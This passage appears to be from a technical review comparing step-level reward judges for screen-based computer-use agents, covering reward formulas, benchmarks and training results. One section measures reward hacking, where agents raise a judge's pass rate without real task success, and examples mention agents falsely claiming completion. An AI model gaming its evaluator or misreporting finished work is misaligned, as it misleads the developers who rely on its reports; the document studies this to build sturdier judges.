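| B2. Press Delete | Milestone | +0.15 | −1.00 | −0.13 |
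| B3. Press Delete again | Wrong action | −0.15 | −1.00 | −1.64 |
| B4. Report completion | Neutral | 0 | −1.00 | −0.89 |

Here the variant works as a step reward should. The mistaken second deletion gets the largest penalty, while the correct deletion before it gets almost none. The detour still gets credit because its run succeeded, but only a third as much as the deletion in the same run.

Averaging also limits the benefit of unnecessary steps. Harmless steps score 0 here, so adding them lowers a positive average but raises a negative one. If every other step scores 0, a single wrong action lowers a run's reward by 0.06 when the run has five steps, but by only 0.02 when it has fifteen.

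### Results with the averaged score

Wan and colleagues trained separate agents for three groups of OSWorld tasks: using Chrome, editing presentations in LibreOffice Impress, and operating-system tasks. Each group had between 12 and 24 training tasks and a similar number of test tasks. Training lasted 75 updates, and every 15 updates they ran the agent through the test tasks three times. They report the average of all these passes, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level only at the end.

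The table gives test success for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, as measured by OSWorld's own checks of the final state.

| Training reward | Chrome (23 tasks) | Impress (23 tasks) | Operating system (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's own check | 12.75% | 30.43% | 25.56% |
| SeekJudge, default | 16.23% | 38.84% | 28.89% |
| SeekJudge, variant | 14.49% | 40.29% | 18.89% |

The default SeekJudge reward beat OSWorld's check in all three groups, even though the test used that same check to measure success. On the Impress training tasks, however, the agent trained with OSWorld's check scored 43.0%, while the one trained with SeekJudge scored 30.1%. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent trained with the check had overfitted to its training tasks. In the first version of the paper, the two rewards hardly differed when Qwen3-VL-8B was the agent, with SeekJudge about one point ahead on Chrome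 and about one point behind on Impress.

The model that produces SeekJudge's run score was trained on about 1,000 runs labelled by OSWorld's checks, so SeekJudge was not fully independent of those checks. When Wan and colleagues replaced the model with a version trained on none of those runs, the success rate on Impress tasks was 36.52%, still six points above that of the agent trained with OSWorld's check.

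The contribution of the step scores is less clear. On Impress, the run score alone gave 33.62%, and adding the average step score raised this to 38.84%. But a yes-or-no verdict from SeekJudge, without step scores, gave 35.94%, so some of the 5.2-point gain only offsets the run score's worse result compared with that simpler verdict.

Results from repeated training runs with UI-TARS had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The full reward's 2.9-point lead over the yes-or-no verdict could easily be chance. Its lead over the run score alone is a little under two standard deviations, and this comparison covers only one agent in one application.

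### Six comparisons of the variant

Wan and colleagues compared the variant with the default for both agents in all three groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Value of one test task | Change with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Change with Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 4.3 points | −1.7 | −4.9 |
| Impress | 4.3 points | +1.5 | −4.6 |
| Operating system | 8.3 points | −10.0 | +10.3 |

The SeekJudge paper concludes that assigning step scores to each action gives no consistent gain. Four of the six changes are smaller than two standard deviations of the difference between single runs. The two operating-system changes are larger than three standard deviations, but one is a gain and the other a loss. There are only 12 operating-system test tasks, so each change is only slightly larger than the effect of one task switching between always solved and never solved. The noise on these tasks is probably also greater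 than the 2-point figure suggests.

Testing each agent 15 times doesn't help much, because the tasks are the same every time. The agent also always chooses its most probable output, so the three passes at each stage are likely to be nearly identical.

The average change across the six comparisons is −1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +6 if the comparisons are treated as independent. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the variant, but it can't rule out a benefit as large as the gains ADMIRE reported over outcome rewards. ADMIRE's baseline, however, had no step information. The default SeekJudge reward already includes the step scores, so the six comparisons test only whether assigning those scores to individual actions helps.

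### Possible reasons for the null result

Wan and colleagues leave step-level credit assignment to future work. They don't test why the variant failed to help, so any explanation is a hypothesis.

The labels may be too noisy. On runs labelled by people, SeekJudge found only about a third of the wrong steps. Averaging 15 step scores reduces independent random errors by a factor of almost four, whereas the variant that assigns each score to its own action leaves those errors at full size. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that random errors mainly slow learning, but that could matter in a training run of only 75 updates.

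The normalisation may also penalise necessary steps. Suppose every run in a group selects slide 3, deletes it and reports completion. The variant compares all these steps with one another, so the deletion gets an advantage of +1.41 and the other two get −0.71. Training then discourages the agent from selecting the slide, even though it must select the slide to delete it. The default gives every step an advantage of zero because the runs are equally good.

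Other methods avoid this penalty. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) counts a reward towards its own step and all the steps before it, so selecting the slide would earn as much from the milestone as deleting it. *ClawGUI* (2026) uses the rewards that followed each step to compare only steps that start from the same screen state, so selecting the slide would be compared with other actions on the same screen, not with deleting it. On a set of phone tasks, this raised the success rate from 14.5% with ordinary GRPO to 17.1%.

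Normalising over all steps can also exaggerate small differences. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded text-based agents for predicting what they would observe next. When every run in a group failed, dividing by the standard deviation scaled these small rewards up to full size. On simulated household tasks, the agents learned to make perfect predictions while their success rate fell to almost zero. Reducing the rewards tenfold made no difference, but removing the division restored the success rate to that of ordinary training.

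SeekJudge's variant is less exposed to this problem because its run scores can differ even when every run fails. Its training success didn't collapse either, averaging 48.93% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 48.91% for the default. Normalising step scores separately from outcomes isn't an obvious remedy, since Shang and colleagues did this with SeekJudge's scores and gained only one point over outcome rewards.

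The small training sets are another possible cause. Each update used eight tasks, so the agent saw each of the 12 operating-system tasks about 50 times, with eight attempts each time. More detailed rewards could have taught it habits that worked only on those tasks. The UI-TARS results fit this explanation, since the variant lowered success by only 1.2 points on the operating-system training tasks but by 10 on the test tasks. But Qwen3-VL-8B gained 10.3 points on the same test tasks, so chance variation on a dozen tasks is at least as plausible.

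### Whether the agent learned to please the judge

Wan and colleagues also ran OSWorld's own checks on every training run to see whether agents were learning to complete tasks or only to pass SeekJudge. If the pass rate rises faster under SeekJudge than under OSWorld's checks, the agent may be exploiting the judge.

The table gives the changes over the 75 updates for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

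| Training reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in OSWorld's pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's own check | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 |
| SeekJudge, default | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

OSWorld's checks confirmed about 70% of the rise in reward under SeekJudge but only 17% under CUAJudge. From the reward alone, a developer would have thought CUAJudge was training the best agent by far. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, but the agent also improved least with it.

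Some of the unconfirmed 4.2 points may be real successes, because OSWorld's checks can reject valid results that their writers didn't anticipate. When Wan and colleagues examined disagreements between rules and a model judge on four benchmarks, people sided with the model more often. Before training had much effect, SeekJudge's pass rate was already 8.2 points above the rate from OSWorld's checks. The gap then grew to 12.4 points, and some of that growth could come from the agent finding more ways to pass the judge without completing the task.

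The check covers only agents trained with the averaged reward. In the per-action variant, a mistaken "milestone" label directly reinforces the action that received it, so an agent might more easily learn to produce actions that look like milestones.

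## Adaptive groups: judging an action by what followed it

After an agent clicks "Continue", the next screenshot can show whether the click registered, but it may take several more steps to see whether the click opened an unwanted account. In October 2026, Shang and colleagues published a critic that uses the screens before and after an action to judge whether it worked, and what the agent did next to judge whether it was useful.

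They argue that earlier critics look at the wrong part of a run. A window of a few steps may end before the evidence appears, while a longer one includes unrelated screens. Their critic divides each finished run into groups of steps with a shared purpose and judges each action in the context of its group. They count SeekJudge among the fixed-window critics, but it fits poorly there because it labels steps from notes on the whole run and can look up any screenshot.

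### What a live critic has to work with

The critic in *GUI-PRA* has a fixed view. Before each action, the critic, a large general-purpose model, scores the agent's proposed actions from 0 to 10, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. Once a run is longer than five steps, the critic keeps only the most recent relevant steps in full and summarizes the earlier ones in a single sentence. It also receives the previous action with its score, and can use tools that locate items on the screen.

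Shortening the history seems to help. On AndroidWorld, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent completed 11.6% of tasks alone, 19.0% with a standard critic and 21.1% with GUI-PRA. Without the shortened history, GUI-PRA's figure fell to 17.2%. The three results with a critic differ by only a few tasks. In two other pairings of agent and critic, GUI-PRA led the standard critic by 5.6 points in one and tied with it in the other.

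In one run, the user wanted to know how many items were on a to-do list. When the list was on screen, the critic gave 10 out of 10 both to answering "3" and to declaring the task complete without answering. It gave the same scores at the next step before lowering the second option's score. A critic given the finished run could check whether the agent had answered, but its score would come too late to change the agent's choice.

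### From a finished run to a score for each action

Shang and colleagues prompt one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do five jobs in order:

1. It reads the instruction and what the agent wrote at each step, then divides the run into consecutive groups. Each group gets a subgoal, such as "narrow the results to under £40".
2. For each group, it writes a reference containing the state the task requires, the constraints to check and a sensible way to proceed. The agent may still take another valid route.
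3. It looks at the group's screenshots and gives every action two labels, one for whether the action worked and one for what it contributed to the subgoal. It can see the later actions in the group while doing this.
4. It uses those labels, the reference and summaries of earlier groups to judge whether the group achieved its subgoal and whether the subgoal helped the task.
5. After judging all the groups, it revises the group labels in the light of the whole run.

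The two labels are independent, so an agent can click what it intended and still do harm. A fixed table converts each pair of labels into a score, and Shang and colleagues use the same table for actions and groups.

| Contribution | Completed | Partly completed | Failed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
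| Exploratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for a step is the product of the two scores:

step reward = action score × revised group score

Suppose the kettle agent types 40 into the maximum-price box, a useful and efficient action that scores 0.8. It never clicks "Apply", so the filtering group is only partly complete and scores 0.4. The action's reward is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Later, the agent looks up delivery times. The action that finds them is decisive for that subgoal and scores 1.0, but the user never asked about delivery, so the group is redundant and scores 0.2. The action's reward is 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is lower than the reward for typing the price limit because filtering was necessary to the task and looking up delivery times was not.

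Multiplying also discards information. If a group fails completely, all its actions get a reward of 0, so a correct click is rewarded the same as the click that ruined the attempt.

Failed runs can still contain rewarded steps. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, an agent had to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting but never found it. The critic rated opening the privacy settings as useful. It rated a later visit to the "Privacy guide" as redundant, because the agent had already seen that the setting wasn't there. It gave 0 to the agent's false claim of completion. In another example, an agent failed to fill a spreadsheet column, then succeeded on its second attempt. The critic put the two attempts in separate groups, so the earlier mistakes got no credit for the later success.

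### Hindsight with and without the result

Judging a step by what came after it is called hindsight credit assignment. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a mathematical version that dates from 2019. It compares two probabilities:

hindsight ratio = probability of the action given the state and the outcome ÷ probability of the action given the state alone

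Suppose an agent chooses guest checkout 30% of the time overall, but 60% of the time in runs that end in a correct purchase. The ratio is 2, so guest checkout gets twice its ordinary credit. An action that is as common in successful runs as it is overall has a ratio of 1 and keeps its ordinary credit.

Tan and colleagues estimate the ratio by adding the successful outcome to the agent's prompt, then measuring how probable the agent's action becomes compared with the other actions in the run. On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 73.8% with this method, compared with 66.1% with GRPO. The method needs no separate critic, but it relies on the agent's own model to identify which actions mattered.

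Another option is to ask a separate model whether each step made progress. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this after telling the model whether the run succeeded, and use its probability of "yes" as the step score. On WebShop, adding these scores to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 59.1% to 72.2%. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler scale for phone agents, with +1 for a necessary action, 0 for a harmless but useless one and −1 for one that takes the task off course.

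Shang and colleagues' prompts don't include the benchmark's verdict on the run. This makes the critic less likely to approve a step just because the run succeeded, or to reject it just because the run failed. But the critic also can't use the verdict to correct a misreading of the final screen.

### Normalising outcomes and steps separately

Shang and colleagues use the step rewards in GRPO, with eight attempts per task. Like Hao and colleagues in StainFlow, they normalise outcomes and step rewards separately, then add the step term, weighted by 0.5, to the outcome advantage.

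*SeekJudge* instead adds the step scores to the run's reward and normalises the total. The table shows the difference for two attempts, A and B, where every step within an attempt has the same score. The better attempt's steps score 0.6 and the other's score 0.2, except in the first row, where all steps score the same. The advantage listed is for A's steps, and B's steps get the same number with the opposite sign.

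| Result | Add, then normalise | Normalise separately |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails, equal step scores | +1 | +1 |
| A succeeds, B fails, A has better steps | +1 | +1.5 |
| A succeeds, B fails, B has better steps | +1 | +0.5 |
| Both fail, A has better steps | +1 | +0.5 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them means the step scores make no difference in the first three rows. In the last row, they make a failed attempt count as much as a real success. Normalising each reward separately preserves these distinctions. With more attempts, adding first loses less information, but it still loses some.

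*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss when training combines several rewards for a whole answer. Normalising each reward separately gave better results on tool use, mathematics and programming, but the experiments didn't test step rewards.

Separate normalisation also lets a developer control how much the step scores count. Wang found that when rewards are added before normalisation and every attempt fails, reducing the step scores' weight has almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Shang and colleagues apply their weight of 0.5 after the division, so lowering it reduces the step scores' effect.

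A small difference between step scores can still have the same effect as a large one. If the scores in the last row were 0.41 and 0.40 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, A's steps would still get +0.5. Fan and colleagues prevent this by never dividing by less than 0.1. With that rule and the same weight, A's steps would get only +0.025.

Fan and colleagues also found a problem with comparing different kinds of action. On WebShop, an untrained agent often selects wrong options and buys wrong products, so selecting and buying score below average, while searching scores well above it. Training on that comparison would teach the agent to search more and buy less, although it can't complete the task without buying. They therefore compare each action only with others of its kind, such as purchases with other purchases. They recommend checking the average score of each kind of action before training.

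Shang and colleagues compare all steps together and tell their critic that navigation can't be decisive, so their formula can penalise necessary steps such as opening a menu. SeekJudge's per-action variant can do this too.

### Which parts improve the judgements

Shang and colleagues tested versions of their critic on CUARewardBench, which has 346 desktop actions labelled by people. They set a threshold of 0.4 to separate approved actions from rejected ones.

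| Version | Accuracy | Good actions approved | Bad actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive groups, product of scores | 81.3% | 87.8% | 73.9% |
| Whole run as one group | 75.7% | 98.4% | 49.7% |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.7% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Adaptive groups, sum of scores | 76.9% | 97.2% | 53.5% |
| Adaptive groups, action score only | 76.6% | 95.6% | 54.8% |
| Adaptive groups, group score only | 73.3% | 92.2% | 51.6% |

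With adaptive groups, the model judged about 26 more actions correctly than with fixed windows and 19 more than with a single group. The improvement came from rejecting more bad actions, though the model also rejected some good ones. The same Qwen model reached only 67.3% and 70.8% with the benchmark's two standard prompts, so the procedure matters as well as the model.

The evidence for multiplying the scores is weaker. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed either number or their average, so if the threshold stayed at 0.4, the product had to reject at least as many actions as the alternatives in the last three rows. It would even reject the useful price-box action, which scores 0.32. A sum with a higher threshold might do just as well. Training doesn't use a threshold, so these accuracy figures don't show which combination produces better agents.

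Looking at later steps also can't replace knowledge of the software. Of 63 mistakes that Shang and colleagues examined, 26 occurred because the critic lacked knowledge of the right menu, setting or syntax. For example, it looked for Chrome's cookie controls in the password manager. In another 14, the critic misread the screen. In one case, it treated an email dated 3/1/2024 as newer than one dated 12/1/2024 and gave full marks for opening the wrong message.

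On a second benchmark, where people had labelled every step, the critic found 57% of the wrong steps, but about 69% of the steps it flagged were correct. An agent trained on these scores would receive penalties for many correct steps.

### A four-point gain on OSWorld

Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice Impress (presentations) and LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets). The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. Both versions with step rewards use the separate normalisation described above.

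| Training | Chrome | Impress | Calc | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Outcome rewards only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Outcome and SeekJudge's step rewards | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| Outcome and adaptive-group rewards | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

Outcome rewards account for 7.8 of the 11.9 points gained over the untrained agent. Adaptive groups add the other 4.1 points, or about six tasks if the test had 140, as the percentages suggest. Adaptive groups did best in all three programs. Since the SeekJudge version uses the same formula, its 3.1-point deficit probably comes from the step scores or chance. Shang and colleagues don't specify which model ran SeekJudge in this comparison, so a difference in model size could also have contributed.

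The amount of noise is hard to judge because the paper reports no spread for the three runs. It does report a single-run result for each method, which is always higher than the three-run average. This result is 40.6% with adaptive groups and 35.7% with outcome rewards alone. If these were among the three runs, the other two averaged about 31.5% with adaptive groups and 27.8% with outcome rewards alone. That much variation would imply a standard error of at least 4 points for the difference between the two averages, which is about as large as the gain.

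*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent when results typically vary by 1.5 points. By the same method, detecting a 4-point gain would take about three runs at that level of noise, but more than 20 with the variation implied here.

The three runs are probably repeated tests of one trained agent, since the untrained agent also has a three-run average. If so, they don't measure how much the result would change if training were repeated. The agents were probably also tested on tasks they had trained on, since OSWorld has 140 tasks in total for these three programs. The SeekJudge experiments kept separate tasks for testing.

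The result is therefore encouraging evidence that hindsight scores can help a 7-billion-parameter agent learn a particular set of tasks. It doesn't establish that the agent would do better on new tasks, or that larger agents would benefit. It also doesn't overturn SeekJudge's finding that per-action scores gave no consistent gain, because SeekJudge used a different formula and tested on held-out tasks.

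### Dependence on the agent's explanations

The critic groups steps using only the instruction and the agent's written responses. Adding screenshots at this stage lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.4%, possibly because similar-looking screens can belong to different subgoals. The method can't group steps reliably if an agent gives no reasons for its actions or describes them wrongly. For example, an agent might say it is filtering the search results while it reads about delivery. The critic could then put this detour in the filtering group instead of a separate, redundant group.

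Shang and colleagues instruct the critic to treat the agent's explanations as claims to check. The critic compares them with screenshots when it labels the actions, but it judges and revises the groups from text alone, so a misread screenshot can affect the group score. Shang and colleagues did not test whether an agent could learn to write explanations that earn higher scores.

Scoring steps in the background adds little delay to training. The system collected 87.9 runs an hour with background scoring, compared with 92.3 without step scores and 60.3 when each new run had to wait for the previous one's scores. The scores still arrive too late to guide the run they describe. If the agent clicks "Continue" and this opens an account, the critic can penalise the click and make the agent less likely to repeat it, but only after the shop has received the user's details.

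## OSWorld-Pro and other tests of step judgments against human labels

An agent's success rate is an indirect measure of its critic, because it also depends on the agent, the training method and luck. Comparing the critic's judgments with human labels is more direct. Researchers have built three sets of such labels, called CUARewardBench, CUAStepBench and OSWorld-Pro. Each benchmark's annotators answered a different question about each step, so scores aren't comparable across benchmarks.

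### What the annotators labelled

For *CUARewardBench*, first released in October 2025, annotators labelled 346 actions from OSWorld runs by seven agents. They looked for good actions that helped a lot without being obvious choices (182) and bad actions that did a lot of harm while looking reasonable (164). They also included bad actions from successful runs and good actions from failed ones, so a judge can't do well just by guessing whether the run succeeded. The paper mentions several stages of quality control, but it doesn't report how often annotators agreed or how they settled disputes.

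For CUAStepBench, the benchmark in *SeekJudge*, Wan and colleagues labelled all 5,634 steps in 278 runs across 177 phone, desktop and web applications. They counted a step as wrong only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its faulty result, so a detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it. They labelled about 500 steps as wrong. The runs are harder than average because they kept only those where their own judge was unsure whether the agent had succeeded.

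One annotator checked every CUAStepBench label twice. The AI agent Codex then flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two annotators reviewed them. They corrected 12 labels and discarded seven cases on which they still disagreed. The reported correction rate of 4.3% matches 12 of 278 verdicts on whole runs, not 12 of 5,634 step labels, so this second review probably covered only whether each run succeeded. The step labels may depend on one person's judgement.

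The largest set of labels appeared in September 2026, in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 305 long desktop tasks. A language model divided them into 2,814 subgoals, which people then checked and corrected. For every step of a recorded run, annotators answered four questions:

- Which subgoal does the step target?
- Is that subgoal feasible in the current environment?
- Does the step make observable progress towards it?
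- Does the step complete it for the first time?

In one task, the agent must prepare a set of business documents, and the first subgoal is to create a spreadsheet in a folder called "server". Opening that folder targets the subgoal and makes progress on it, but doesn't complete it. The runs average about 55 steps, and four answers per step give 67,264 labels.

Each annotator worked with an experienced reviewer, who labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's answers. The reviewer then went through the differences and gave feedback. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to rework the task. The project took more than 5,000 hours.

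### Accuracy when good and bad actions are balanced

Accuracy is a reasonable summary on CUARewardBench because good and bad actions are almost equally common. A judge that approved everything would score only 52.6%. Shang and colleagues list GPT-5 at 77.7% with one of the benchmark's standard prompts and 74.9% with the other, and their adaptive-group critic at 81.3%.

GPT-5 scored similarly with both prompts but was much stricter with one of them. When the prompt showed the run only up to the result of the action, GPT-5 approved 92.3% of good actions and rejected 61.6% of bad ones. When the prompt showed the whole run and also asked for the first mistake and any unnecessary steps, GPT-5 approved only 64.8% of good actions but rejected 86.0% of bad ones.

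Another option is to let the judge abstain. *CUARewardBench* combines three verdicts from two models and answers only if all three agree. In the first version of the paper, 81.7% of the ensemble's approvals and 85.1% of its rejections were right. In the ICML 2026 version, these figures are 83.1% and 86.2%. But the original percentages imply that the ensemble gave a verdict on only about 156 of the 346 actions and rejected 40 of the 164 bad ones. Training could treat the abstentions as neutral, though no one has tested this ensemble in reinforcement learning.

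### Accuracy when one step in eleven is wrong

Accuracy is misleading on CUAStepBench. A judge that approved every step would be right 91% of the time without finding a single error. Wan and colleagues therefore use three other measures:

precision = errors correctly flagged ÷ all steps flagged

recall = errors correctly flagged ÷ all errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table's accuracy column is calculated from each judge's precision and recall, assuming exactly 500 errors.

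| Judge | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | None | – | 0% | 0 | 91.1% |
| Flag every step | None | 8.9% | 100% | 16.3 | 8.9% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5 | 86.2% |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2 | 91.7% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9 | 91.1% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0 | 90.4% |
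| Adaptive groups | Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6% | 57.2% | 39.9 | 84.7% |
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 | 90.9% |

The most accurate judge, CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B, misses seven out of every eight errors. The two judges with the highest F1 are both less accurate than a judge that approved every step would be. CUAJudge and OS-Themis normally judge whole runs, so Wan and colleagues gave them SeekJudge's prompt for labelling steps, which may not suit them. OS-Themis does slightly worse than a judge that flagged every step would.

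The adaptive-group critic's precision is 30.6%, so about 31 of every 100 steps it flags are actually wrong. Among steps picked at random, only nine in 100 would be wrong, so the flags are informative. But an agent penalised for every flagged step would be penalised for more than two correct steps for each wrong one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. The critic flags about 13% of correct steps and 57% of wrong ones. Removing the flagged steps from a set of examples for imitation would reduce the share of wrong steps from 8.9% to 4.6%. The SeekJudge version with the best F1 would leave 5.5% but discard fewer correct steps. In reinforcement learning, Rad and colleagues' model implies that such flags are still useful if the critic's mistakes are random, but systematic mistakes could teach the agent to avoid necessary steps.

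Some of the 69 may be wasted steps rather than useful ones. CUAStepBench labels harmless detours as correct, but Shang and colleagues score a redundant step at 0.2 or lower. If they also used their CUARewardBench threshold of 0.4 here, their critic would flag many detours by design, and a small penalty for those might help training.

The benchmark also has no human score for single steps. An independent expert who judged whether whole runs had succeeded reached an F1 of 82.2, so these runs were difficult even for people to judge. Without a similar test on steps, it's unclear how far above 45.7 a judge could realistically get.

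### Completion is easier to judge than progress

In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues compared the human reviewers' initial answers with the annotators' labels and gave the same questions to three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and the cheaper Luna). They scored each question by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for Yes and No answers, which gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one. The last column shows how often the judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run.

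| Judge | Target | Feasible | Progress | Completion | Final status of subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% |

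With maximum reasoning, Sol nearly matches the human reviewers at judging which subgoal a step targets and whether the step completes it. It trails them by almost 20 points on progress and almost 30 on feasibility. Its feasibility score of 61.9 is closer to the roughly 46 that a judge would get by always answering "feasible" than to the reviewers' score.

The two strong results are partly due to how Wang and colleagues set up the test. A step can target only the subgoal the agent is already working on or one that follows it, so the first question has few plausible answers. They also score completion only on steps where the judge got the earlier questions right, which removes many confusing steps. But the last column doesn't have this restriction, and Sol is only 1.5 points behind the reviewers there.

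Wang and colleagues suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective. For example, if an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, people could reasonably disagree about whether the step made progress. The reviewers and annotators did disagree more on these two questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.987 for the target, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. But all four values are high, so subjectivity explains only a small part of the models' shortfall.

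Differences in instructions may explain more of the gap. The annotators followed a detailed guide, under which checking finished work usually doesn't count as progress and a substitute for a missing file doesn't make a subgoal feasible. In the published prompt, the models are only asked to answer Yes or No on whether the subgoal is "feasible, being progressed towards, and completed", so they could be marked wrong under rules they weren't given. Testing the models with the annotators' guide would show how much of the gap comes from the missing rules rather than poor judgement.

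### More reasoning makes judges too optimistic

More reasoning raised Sol's score on judging completion from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its score on feasibility from 67.5 to 61.9. Annotators marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible on 15.3% of steps. Sol did so on 9.7% without reasoning and on 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Even if all of those 5.1% were correct, Sol missed about two thirds of the infeasible cases.

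Feasibility can be hard to judge from the screen. A menu option may seem to be missing until the agent opens the right submenu, and a model that reasons for longer may think of more places where the option could be. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation. The pattern is also less clear for the smaller models. Terra's feasibility score fell from 65.2 with no reasoning to 62.0 with maximum reasoning, while Luna's was 58.9 at both settings.

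This optimism could affect training. In the labelled runs, agents spent an average of 18.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal they attempted. If a judge rates such a subgoal as feasible, it may count some of those steps as progress and reward the agent for continuing when it should stop and report the problem.

### Rewarding completed subgoals or each step's progress

These results are a reason to train agents with rewards for completing subgoals rather than for every step that seems to make progress. Models judge completion more reliably than progress, and judging it doesn't require an expensive model. Luna's completion score is within a point of Sol's, at about 5 cents a run instead of 82. But Luna's progress score of 52.8 is little better than guessing.

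Completion rewards also avoid two problems with progress rewards. An agent can't earn more by adding approved steps, because each subgoal counts only once. It earns nothing for persisting with an infeasible subgoal, unless the judge mistakenly marks it complete.

The disadvantage of completion labels is that they give less frequent feedback than progress labels. Annotators marked progress on 59.8% of steps but completion on only 10.6%. Agents took an average of 6.2 steps to complete a subgoal, and a reward at the end of the subgoal doesn't show which of those steps helped. Rewarding each completed subgoal is still much more specific than giving one outcome reward for 55 steps, and it gives credit to an agent that completes eight of nine subgoals before failing.

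Judges are also good at identifying which subgoal a step targets, so a developer could divide the reward for a completed subgoal among the steps that targeted it. But wasted steps would also get a share, and even a run that completes every subgoal can contain long stretches of them. Excluding them would again require judging whether each step made progress.

The case for completion rewards is strongest for tasks like those in OSWorld-Pro, where each subgoal depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues excluded tasks that they couldn't arrange in such a sequence. If an agent can reach the goal by several routes, even a perfect judge of completion may give no credit for a valid shortcut, as happened with ADMIRE's ordered milestones. Wang and colleagues leave using their labels in reinforcement learning to future work, so no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of reward using these judges.

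### Offline accuracy and training gains

Better agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a better agent. SeekJudge's averaged and per-action rewards came from the same judge, yet test success differed between the two by up to 10 points. The reward formula and chance can therefore affect success more than a few points of F1.

Offline tests can also miss errors that become common only during training, because a fixed set of recorded runs contains few examples of behaviour that agents learn in order to satisfy a judge. In judging whole runs on CUAStepBench, CUAJudge had higher precision (72.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 78.6% with GPT-5-mini) than SeekJudge-9B (68.6%). But during training, OSWorld's own checks confirmed far less of the improvement under CUAJudge than under SeekJudge. CUAJudge went from passing 7.4 percentage points fewer runs than those checks to passing 17.7 points more.

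Offline scores still have some value. In *SeekJudge*, the judge with the highest F1 on whole runs also produced the best agents:

| Judge | F1 on whole runs | Average test success after training |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2 | 29.8% |
| CUAJudge | 66.7–68.5, depending on the model | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 59.8 | 24.1% |

The success rates are averages over two agents and three groups of OSWorld tasks. CUAJudge and OS-Themis produced almost equally good agents, even though their F1 scores differed by roughly seven to nine points. SeekJudge also gave graded rewards, while the other two gave only pass or fail, so its lead may not come from accuracy alone.

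The only comparable evidence on step judgements comes from Shang and colleagues. With the same Qwen3.6-27B model, their critic had an F1 of 39.9 on CUAStepBench, compared with 36.3 for SeekJudge. Their critic also produced better agents, but only by about three points, which could be chance.

Research on reward models for general-purpose language models is also divided on how well benchmark scores predict usefulness. *CE-RM* (2026) describes a notable gap between reward models' benchmark results and their usefulness in reinforcement learning, and attributes it partly to tests that only compare pairs of answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) found that scores on its benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection, but warns that a high score is not enough for PPO because results also depend on the training setup. A well-designed test can therefore help a developer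 choose a judge for best-of-n selection, but no one has shown such a correlation for step critics on screen-based tasks.

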